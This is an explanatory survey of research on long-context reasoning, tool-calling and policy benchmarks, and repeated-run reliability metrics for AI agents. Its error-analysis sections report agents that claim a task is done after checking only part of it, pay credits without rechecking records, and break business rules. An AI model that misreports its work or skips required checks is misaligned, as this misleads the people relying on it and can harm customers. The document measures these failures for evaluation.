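Distraction can't explain these drops, so Du and colleagues tested whether the distance between the evidence and the question could. They put the evidence directly before the question and all the blank spaces in front of both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

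Du and colleagues conclude that length alone lowers accuracy, which is slightly more than their tests show. Masking the filler still left the evidence far from the question, and moving the evidence next to the question still let the model attend to the blanks. The same results would follow if models had two separate weaknesses, one with long distances and one with meaningless filler. Under either explanation, the models had the evidence but failed to use it.

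The result is much weaker for larger models. Du and colleagues tested three closed models using only blank spaces as filler, and did not check their recitation because the models sometimes refused to recite. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right at every length. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 1.0 points on exam questions and Gemini lost 3.9, but Gemini gained 6.2 points on school maths. A Claude Sonnet model lost 67.6 points on the exam questions, a drop so much larger than the other two that a refusal or formatting problem seems as likely a cause as a failure to reason.

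Mistral did much better on long inputs when it first copied out the relevant evidence, then solved the problem in a new, short prompt containing only that copy. On school maths at 26,250 tokens, its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The same method raised GPT-4o's accuracy by at most four points on question-answering tasks from RULER.

### Looking something up after reasoning

A model can copy the evidence first only if it is clear at the start which evidence the task requires. In agent work, that often depends on the results of earlier steps. For example, an agent may have to work out which supplier sent a faulty part before it can look up that supplier's contract.

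*RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) compared the two situations using a long list of numbered keys, each with a random string as its value. The prompt either named the key or posed a maths problem whose answer was the key. On inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right value 80.6% of the time when the prompt named the key and 27.1% when the model had to work it out. On inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the figures fell to 25.5% and 2.2%.

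On the shorter inputs, Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off wrote only 236 more tokens on average in the second task, but its accuracy fell from 82.2% to 47.6%, so the extra length can't explain the drop. Bad arithmetic isn't the main cause either, because the models usually solved the maths problems.

To find out what went wrong, Whitecross and Rahimi took runs in which the maths was right and stopped each one just as the model began to look up the value. They then inserted the correct key and the exact beginning of its entry, so that the model only had to copy the rest. Llama still copied it correctly only 40.7% of the time on the shorter inputs. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that the key was 2880, received the start of that entry, and continued with "aNdVypRo8F" instead of the correct value, "oWIO76jOH4". Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the text a model writes while reasoning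 interferes with copying, and call the effect "lost in thought".

They reduced it by training models to mark their quotations from the input. Inside a marked quotation, the software allows only tokens that continue a passage in the input. On long inputs, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at looking up a value after a maths problem from 7.5% to 86.3%. All the models in these experiments had seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

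### Harder searches in the same number of tokens

Jain and Velingker (2026) tested frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*. In the basic task, the model gets a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, or 128,000 tokens, and has to find the only five in a row that are in alphabetical order. Other versions change the task but keep the length. Some include eight near misses, which are alphabetical runs of five with one neighbouring pair swapped.

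| Version | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the ordered run of five | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Same, with near misses scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Same, with near misses grouped around the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23% | 12% | 2% |

The second and third rows have the same number of tokens and the same number of near misses, and differ only in how the near misses are arranged. Opus 4.6 scores 1% when they are scattered and 98% when they are together. When they are together, a model that finds one has found the right area and can compare the candidates side by side, but when they are scattered it has to keep searching and check each one separately.

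Accuracy depends on the number of items as well as the number of tokens. When Jain and Velingker used shorter strings to fit 60,000 of them into the same input length of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. For both scores, the model could write up to 128,000 tokens. The limit for the table's scores was 16,000, and reaching it was the main cause of failure, so the near-zero scores partly measure how much checking a model can do before it has to stop. A larger limit also helped GPT-5.4 on the harder versions, but it always scored lower on them than on the basic task.

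Random strings also make the task harder than most real text would. On words from real documents, scattered near misses lowered Opus 4.6's score only from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's unchanged at 36%.

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, looked for similar effects in 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each question they measured three properties of the evidence. Scope is the share of the document that the evidence takes up. Reasoning depth is the longest chain of steps that depend on one another, so comparing the release years of two films has a depth of two: finding the years, then comparing them. Dispersion measures how widely the evidence is spread:

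dispersion = other text between the first and last pieces of evidence / all other text in the document

If a document has 100,000 tokens of other text and 40,000 of them lie between the first and last pieces of evidence, dispersion is 0.4.

Qin and colleagues then estimated how the scores of four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed with each property when the other properties stayed the same. They compared questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles within each question source.

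| Property | Change in score from low to high |
|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.1 points |
| Document length | −1.7 points |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 points |
| Dispersion | −1.1 points |

Longer documents lowered scores by 2.0 points when the evidence was widely spread and by 1.1 when it was close together. Qin and colleagues describe the 2.0-point drop as a sharp decline, but both drops are much smaller than those in the synthetic tests. The study is observational, so questions with scattered evidence may be harder for reasons that the statistical model of the scores leaves out. The estimates of reasoning depth come from an AI annotator, which agreed exactly with a second one on only 65.6% of the questions.

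Short inputs can be hard too. *CL-bench Life* (2026) gave ten frontier models group chats, personal notes and activity logs averaging 19,400 tokens. The best, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks, and success was not strongly related to input length. In group chats, the models often confused one person with another.

### When the input is an agent's own history

A fact's position in the input no longer explains much of the accuracy loss in recent models by itself, at least for simple facts. Interference from similar text and the difficulty of the search explain more, and researchers have found both effects in frontier models from the first half of 2026. The evidence that length itself lowers accuracy, and that reasoning disrupts copying, comes mainly from models with seven or eight billion parameters. The few results for late-2026 models, such as GPT-6 Astra's small loss from extra pages, suggest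 that these weaknesses are shrinking.

An agent's history is a hard case because old drafts, failed attempts and instructions for finished tasks all resemble what the agent needs now. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by giving agents the same 420 SWE-bench Pro tasks, either with a fresh session for each task or in continuous sessions of up to 40 tasks from the same project.

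With a 200,000-token window and automatic summaries of older history, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did almost as well in continuous sessions as in fresh ones. A million-token window kept up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, so less information was removed, but Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower in continuous sessions than in fresh ones, GPT-5.4 4.3 points lower and DeepSeek v4 Pro 15.1 points lower.

Part of the loss may come from how agents work once they have a history. In continuous sessions, all three agents inspected 24% to 32% fewer files. On GAIA2, a test of personal assistants, they wrote less from the second task on, long before the context window was full. They also reused their own scripts without checking them. One script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, which was enough for the original task but not necessarily for later ones. Runs with fixed limits like this succeeded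 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that accuracy depends on the number of steps rather than the length of the history. Mittal gave nine mostly small or older models the same operations with either a full or a shortened history, and accuracy fell faster with the shortened one. But shortening the history also removed the models' earlier work, and the tasks had at most 32 operations, so the result is weak evidence about histories of 900,000 tokens. It does show that cutting text can remove something the agent needs. Froger and colleagues found the same when they reduced the context window on GAIA2 to 32,000 tokens, which lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points even in fresh sessions.

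Developers therefore have reason to remove superseded drafts from an agent's history, repeat the current request at the end, and have the agent copy out the exact lines it needs before using them. Training can also help. Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on tasks that continued an existing session of about 100,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, which was not part of the training, the model scored 6.0 points lower in continuous sessions than in fresh ones. The gap was 21.9 points when the model was instead trained on the same kind of data one task at a time.

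## Benchmark scores on calling tools and following rules

An agent that has copied the right line from its history still has to turn it into a correct tool call, and to recognise when the rules forbid the call a customer is asking for. Frontier models have nearly mastered writing correct calls for simple requests, and most of the recent benchmarks focus on recognising forbidden ones.

### Checking a single call

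The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which a group at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2024, began with single calls. The model gets a request and a list of functions, and has to write the right call. In an example from *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), the request is for a compound return over five years. For $10,000 at 4%, the call might look like this:

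```
calculate_compound_interest(principal=10000, rate=0.04, years=5)
```

The grader can check the call without running it. It parses the call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from each argument and its value, and compares the tree with the accepted answer. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this method allows differences in formatting and argument order but requires the correct types. The model can put `years` first, but `years="5"` fails because the value is text instead of a number. A rate of 4.0 has the right type but fails because the value is wrong.

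BFCL includes requests that none of the listed functions can satisfy, and a model fails these if it calls a function anyway.

Later versions moved towards agent work. The second added requests contributed by users, and the third added multi-turn conversations. *RC-GRPO* (2026) describes the multi-turn part as 200 human-curated cases, typically of three to ten turns, in which the model operates simulated services such as a file system and a support-ticket system. If the model renames a file in the second turn, later calls have to use the new name. The fourth version also covers web search and memory.

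*Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score near the maximum on the original single calls and still fail the multi-turn categories. A single request usually contains every value the call needs, so the model only has to put each one in the right place. In a conversation, it has to collect the values, keep track of what earlier calls changed, and get every call right.

The single-call tests also have no business rules, so they can't show whether a correct call is also a permitted one.

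### A change that the airline forbids

Mei Davis's refund is a task from the shop half of τ-bench. The airline half has 50 tasks, 13 tools, 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 US cities. The agent has the airline's written policy. The language model that plays the customer receives its own instructions and the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls.

In one task from Yao and colleagues, the customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, but the agent can cancel the reservation and book a new one. A successful attempt goes roughly like this:

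1. The agent looks up the reservation and sees that it is basic economy.
2. It refuses the change and offers to cancel and rebook.
3. The customer agrees, and the agent searches for flights and reads back the details.
4. After an explicit yes, it cancels the old reservation and books the new flight.

In the last step, the agent has to work out from the policy how many free bags the customer gets, which depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin. The booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, even if it is wrong.

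In the correct final database, the old reservation is cancelled and the right new one is booked. An agent fails if it makes the forbidden change. It also fails if it refuses and does nothing else, because the customer still doesn't have the new flight.

Only one final state counts as correct, so the customer's hidden instructions have to settle every choice, including how to pay. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous instructions in the shop tasks by running each task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examining the tasks it rarely or never solved. Real customers are often undecided, in which case several outcomes would be acceptable.

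GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 paper, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 20.0% and 10.8%. In *TAU-bench Retail*, a table on Princeton's HAL leaderboard, three models from around the start of 2025 completed 83, 82 and 81 of the 115 shop tasks (72.2%, 71.3% and 70.4%). They performed about equally well, but running the whole test cost about $46 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $270 with o1 and $1,135 with GPT-4.5. Later airline scores on this version are less informative because 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, according to HAL's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

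### When the customer also has tools

In both halves of τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. In technical support, the customer can too, because they hold the broken device. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose simulated customers have 30 tools of their own for inspecting and operating a phone.

Suppose a customer's mobile data has stopped working. The agent can see the account but not the phone, so it has to ask the customer to read out the status bar and switch off airplane mode if it is on. The agent may also have to enable roaming on the account. At the end, a program checks whether the phone's data connection works.

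Barres and colleagues combined small faults like these into 2,285 tasks, then selected 114 with two to nine faults each. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the selected tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49%. In the same study, GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks.

Much of the difficulty came from having to work through another person. When Barres and colleagues let the agent control the phone as well, the success rate rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 points for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Longer tasks were also harder, and when the models had to guide a customer, both had success rates close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

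Simulated customers make mistakes as well. Reviewers read conversations from all three domains and found that customer errors made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the shop ones and 6% of the telephone ones. With that simulator, even a faultless agent could be expected to score only about 87% on the airline tasks. The telephone customers were more reliable because the simulated phone limited what they could see and do.

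The telephone tasks are now saturated. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, or about one failure each in 114 tasks. Both models came out less than a year after the benchmark.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the companies that host models, runs the airline tasks continuously to compare hosts, and sends tool-calling traffic to those that do best. *τ²-Bench: Airline* (OpenRouter, 2026) shows GPT-5.1 in first place on 20 November with 80.0%, but OpenRouter says it chose the test to measure differences between hosts, not the ability of models. Model scores alone don't show customers that the same model can call tools less reliably on one company's servers than on another's.

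### Banking, voice and corrected tasks

Sierra, the customer-service software company behind these benchmarks, released τ³-Bench in March 2026. It corrected many of the old tasks, partly in response to an audit by Amazon, and added the banking and voice tests. The text version now has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026).

The banking agent has to search for its tools as well as its rules. It starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in the bank's 698 documents, so the agent can't call one of those until it finds the right document. Tasks take between one and 33 tool calls. In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the card's policy and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead.

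When Shi and colleagues released this test, the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. With 97 tasks, the margin of error is about ten points, so the three are effectively tied. The top score has doubled since March, a gain well outside that margin even allowing for differences between the two test setups. All three models also score higher than the 39.7% Claude Opus 4.5 achieved when given exactly the right documents, which suggests they have improved at applying the rules as well as finding them.

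Voice agents do much worse than text agents. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) ran 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks as spoken calls, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI that take in and produce speech directly. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% when callers spoke clearly in American accents and didn't interrupt, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, background noise, dropped audio and interruptions.

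The tools, policies and grader are the same as in the text version, so the gap comes from the models and the medium. Much of the gap is probably due to time to think. A text agent can reason silently before each step, while a caller expects an answer within a second or so. Text models that don't reason first score only about 54%. Bad audio accounts for the rest. If the agent mishears one letter of an email address, it looks up the wrong customer, the identity check fails, and it can't go on to the request. Ray and colleagues read 91 failed calls and attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the agents, not to the simulated callers. In May, Barres (2026) wrote that voice agents had closed most of the gap to non-reasoning text models in about eight months, but by the figures in the paper this is true only for clean audio.

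The table keeps the versions apart. Each row starts with a score from the study that introduced the test.

| Test | Tasks | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, original (2024) | 115 | 61.2% (GPT-4o) | 72.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Airline, original (2024) | 50 | 35.2% (GPT-4o) | – |
| Airline, τ² (2025) | 50 | 56% (GPT-4.1) | 80.0% (GPT-5.1) |
| Telephone, τ² (2025) | 114 | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
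| Banking (2026) | 97 | 25.5% (GPT-5.2) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |
| Voice, realistic audio (2026) | 278 | 38% (xAI) | – |

All of these are single-attempt scores, and they fall when an agent has to succeed on every one of several attempts.

Many websites mix the versions. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9% and cites the original 2024 code as its source, although a model released in 2026 may well have been tested on a later version. Steel.dev lists GPT-5.2 at 69.9%, far below the 85% that the older GPT-5 scored in the voice study's text comparison. The most likely explanation is that only the Steel.dev figure includes the banking tasks, since three domains at 85% and banking at 25.5% average about 70%.

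### Hundreds of tools through one protocol

A bank or a shop in these simulations has a few dozen tools, all written by the same team. An office agent may have to use a calendar, a code repository, a database and a chat service from four different companies. Before late 2024, a developer usually had to write a separate connection for each.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these connections. Each service runs a small program called a server. The agent's scaffold gets a list of tools from the server, with each tool's description and expected arguments, and adds it to the model's context. The model writes a call, the server runs it, and the result comes back in a standard form. *MCP-Universe* (2025) repeats the nickname "USB-C of AI", after the connector that replaced many incompatible ones.

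This convenience creates a new problem for the model, which may be given dozens of unfamiliar tools with similar descriptions. Three benchmarks test how well models handle this on real servers.

| Benchmark | Servers | Tools | Tasks | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | 11 | 133 | 231 | – |
| Toolathlon | 32 | 604 | 108 | 26.8 turns with tool calls |
| MCP-Atlas | 36 | 220 | 1,000 | 9.8 calls in the reference solution |

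*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an average of about 15 tools per task, of which it needs about four. The rest are plausible distractors. The request never names a tool or a service, and almost every task requires at least two servers.

In a sample task published by Scale AI, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, and for the start date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" among those that began between 2015 and 2023. The agent must infer that the paper is in a public archive and the campaigns are in the company's own Notion workspace. Three campaigns tie at 15%, which complicates the task.

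A judge model compares the final answer with a list of factual claims, five in this case, and scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0. The agent passes if the average is at least 0.75. GPT-5 found all three campaigns and passed. GLM 4.5, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 0.4. It found the paper, then looked for the campaigns in an unrelated store of construction-company records and reported that it couldn't find them.

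This test is lenient in two ways. On a task with four claims, an answer that omits one still passes. The judge also receives only the answer, so an agent that damaged a file along the way would lose no points. But grading the answer lets an agent use any method, including one the task's author didn't think of.

Claude Opus 4.5 originally led MCP-Atlas with 62.3%. In April 2026, Scale AI changed the judge, let agents retry after temporary tool errors, and replaced the 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls. The same model then scored 69.8%, 7.5 points higher. Under the new rules, Muse Spark 1.1 now leads with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. The margins of error are about ±2 points, so the order at the top is uncertain.

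Scores on Toolathlon have more room to improve. Its tasks are longer, its instructions are deliberately vague, and scripts check the state of the software after each task. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a top score of 38.6%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. By mid-2026, the highest score on LLM Stats was 59.9%, from Claude Opus 4.8, though all the scores there were reported by the models' developers.

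OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra omits the τ-bench family and MCP-Atlas but includes AutomationBench, where models have more room to improve.

### Five kinds of error

The error analyses in these papers use different categories, but most failures involving tools fit into five groups. The percentages below are shares of the failures on each benchmark, not of all tasks.

| Error | Example | Share of failures |
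|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool, or none | Answering from memory when the task requires a search | 9.0% wrong tool, 10.5% no tool (MCP-Atlas) |
| Wrong argument | Exchanging a lamp for one that doesn't fit the request | 6.9% malformed calls (MCP-Atlas); 55% wrong values or wrong information (τ-bench shop) |
| Skipped check | Paying a credit because the customer says the bank approved it | about 4% (banking) |
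| Broken rule | Changing a basic economy flight | 25% wrong decisions (τ-bench shop); about 5% wrong order of actions (banking) |
| False report of completion | Saying that every address is corrected after checking one order | not counted separately |

Failing to call any tool was mainly a weakness of particular models. OpenAI's o3 Pro, which is strong at mathematics, made no tool call in 40.1% of its failed MCP-Atlas tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 made none in 9.1% of its failed tasks, and it failed far fewer tasks. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of its failures caused by tool errors gives a fairer comparison. Tool errors caused o3 Pro to fail about 32% of all tasks and Opus 4.7 about 7%.

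A wrong argument is easy to catch when it makes the call invalid. If the agent sends text where a function expects a number, the server returns an error and the agent can try again. A wrong argument in a valid call is harder to catch, as with the lamp in the table. In τ-bench, a customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably one with an AC adapter, and GPT-4o chose the wrong one from the shop's stock. The item existed and the call was valid, so the software accepted it, and the simulated customer approved it without checking the features. Single-call tests like those in BFCL rarely produce this error, because the request already contains the value.

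Agents skipped a check in the simulated bank, where an agent files a dispute over a card payment and the system reports that the dispute is under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many agents paid without rechecking the record. Only about 4% of the failures were of this kind, but a dishonest customer could cause this failure deliberately and repeatedly, so its share in a simulation with scripted customers is a poor guide to what it would cost a real bank.

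Agents often break rules about the order of steps. In one example, a bank automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending. When a customer asked to file a dispute and raise the limit, many agents handled the requests in the order they were given. Each call was allowed on its own, but making them in that order made the task impossible.

A larger share of the banking failures, about 23%, came from inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions. When customers asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed they meant credit cards. On MCP-Atlas, too, 63.3% of failures had causes other than the tool calls, such as stopping early or misinterpreting the results. The mix of causes changed quickly between model generations. GPT-5.4 stopped too early in 41.4% of its failures and GPT-5.5 in only 3.6%, but GPT-5.5 more often gathered the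 right evidence and then combined it wrongly. A model assigned these causes, so small differences in their percentages mean little.

None of these analyses has a separate category for false reports of completion. In τ-bench, a customer wants the address corrected on all open orders, and the agent stops after checking one. The database comparison records a failure whether the agent then admits that it checked only one order or says that everything is done. The difference matters to a business because an agent that admits the gap can hand the case to a colleague, while a customer who is told that everything is done may not find out until a parcel goes to the wrong house. In OpenAI's own tests, the rate on an internal hallucination benchmark fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes the improvement as fewer misleading claims about what the model can do, a problem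 related to false reports of completion but not quite the same.

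## What repeated runs of the same task show about reliability

Two agents can have the same average success rate but fail in different ways, and testers can tell them apart only by running each task several times. If one always fails on exchanges and always succeeds on refunds, a shop can send the exchanges to its staff. If the other fails on one request in four at random, the staff have to check every request.

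### Every attempt, or at least one

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, whereas the older pass@k is the probability that it succeeds on at least one. As k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises. Even benchmark teams mix up the terms. The leaderboard of CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, has a column headed pass@1 but defines it as success in at least one trial, which would be pass@3 with three trials per task.

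Testers estimate both measures by running each task n times and counting the successes, c:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the first formula gives the share of sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. Then pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75, and pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. However, pass@4 is 1, because only two runs failed and any four must include a success. The tester then averages the results over all the tasks.

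The table compares two agents that both succeed 75% of the time.

| | Always solves the same three quarters of the tasks | Solves every task three times in four |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| pass^8 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| pass@8 | 0.75 | over 0.9999 |

These are the extremes, because for an average success rate p, pass^k always lies between p^k and p. It is closer to p when an agent tends to fail the same tasks each time. METR's 80% time horizon doesn't distinguish the two agents either, because it is based on average success on tasks of a given length.

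For a bug fix with good tests, pass@k can be the more useful number, since the agent can keep trying until the tests pass. For a refund agent, pass^k is the better measure, because the first attempt moves money and customers with the same request expect the same answer.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61.2% of τ-bench's retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight runs, was below 25%. If its chance of success were 61.2% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It therefore solved some tasks reliably, but far fewer than the average suggested.

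*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports many more repeats of each task for current models. It introduced a benchmark of 507 business workflows, and each model attempted every workflow 20 times.

| Model | All 20 attempts (pass^20) | At least one of 20 (pass@20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.9% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 86.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.6% | 93.9% |
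| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.9% | 89.4% |

Kimi K3 can complete almost all of these workflows at least occasionally, but it completes fewer than a fifth of them dependably. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by average success, at 58.3%, but second by pass^20. It resembles an agent that always solves the same tasks, since its pass^20 would be close to zero if it had a 58.3% chance on every workflow. On this benchmark, Astra improved on GPT-5.2 much more in reliability than in average success. Its pass^20 is four times as high, while its average is 12 points above GPT-5.2's 46.3%.

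The pass^20 figures in *One Success Isn't Reliability* are slightly high because the paper estimates them by raising each workflow's observed success rate to the 20th power. A workflow with 19 successes in 20 attempts therefore counts as 0.36 rather than 0. GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 attempts for 44 workflows, or 8.7%, compared with the reported pass^20 of 11.8%.

On easier tasks, repeated runs mostly give the same result. In *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), models attempted 21 web programming tasks three times each. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once. The task it never solved accounts for three of the five failures. The other two fell on one or two tasks, so it solved either 18 or 19 tasks every time.

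Some failures also recur reliably, so more attempts would not help much with them. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not get every decision right in all three attempts on any task, and the best agent did so on only 11% of the tasks.

Consistency is hard to measure precisely. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran tasks five times each, and 24 tasks succeeded at least once but only 12 succeeded every time. The share of tasks whose results varied ranged from 18% for one OpenAI model to 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. The Sonnet model's figure was 25% in a separate set of runs under the same configuration, so a difference between two agents in a single set of repeats can be partly luck.

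### Twelve measures of reliability

A refund agent that succeeds on all eight runs of the same request may still fail when a customer words it differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and defines twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. It draws on engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators look at more than the average failure rate.

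| Dimension | Metric | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | Similarity of the mix of actions across runs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequence of actions across runs |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults, environment and wording (three metrics) | Accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
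| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Probability that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no constraint |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

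With five runs per task, an agent's outcome consistency on a task is 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The first version of the study, released in February 2026, mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a zero. Readers spotted the error, and the final version uses the formula in the table.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of cases would still score well. They report it separately as

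safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends most of the same measures for banks' agents, but keeps them separate instead of combining them into an overall score. The bank would set a minimum for each measure before testing.

The final study covers 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in spring 2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that earlier reviewers had found free of errors. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, to reduce randomness in how the model picks its next token. Results still varied, because servers process requests in changing batches and tiny rounding differences can change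 which token the model picks.

To test robustness, they had GPT-4o rewrite each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also changed date formats and field names, and made tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records for violations such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

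### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where an agent has to navigate the open web on its own. The newest models were all noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores.

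Averaging the tracker's scores for the five most accurate and the five least accurate of the 15 agents shows where the gains are.

| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Accuracy more than doubles while reliability rises by 0.12, but the two scales aren't comparable. The overall reliability score rises slowly partly because of how it is calculated. Robustness starts at 0.90 and has little room to rise, and an agent that fails every task scores 1 for outcome consistency. The small gain in consistency is better evidence that reliability is improving slowly, since even the most accurate agents remain well short of the maximum consistency score.

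When agents repeated the same task, they tended to use the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. This makes an agent's work harder to audit even when the result is right. Token use and cost also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA.

Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults, but the test was mild. The test program made 20% of tool calls fail at first and then, according to the paper's pseudocode, retried each failed call up to three times with a rising chance of success. About one in ten failures survived all three retries, so the agent saw an error on roughly 2% of its calls. Rewording the task had a larger effect, and several models did markedly worse on reworded GAIA questions. The same kind of rewording did little harm to most of the leading models on the airline tasks, probably because those tasks allow few valid sequences of tool calls.

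Safety did improve. The newest models broke far fewer constraints, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

The study uses only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and an old model as the safety judge. It also has few airline tasks, and running them more times can't make up for that. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs of the same task from differences between tasks, and more runs reduce only the uncertainty from run-to-run variation. With 26 tasks, the 95% interval around an 80% success rate is roughly plus or minus 15 percentage points.

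### Whether more accurate agents are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because agents with equal accuracy can differ a great deal in consistency. In their data, three agents on the tracker have accuracies between 49.9% and 52.8%, but their outcome consistency is 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. They accept that an agent that always succeeds would need no separate measurement, since it is also perfectly consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect.

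High accuracy forces consistency up, because an agent that rarely fails has few tasks on which its results can vary. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.74 at 93%.

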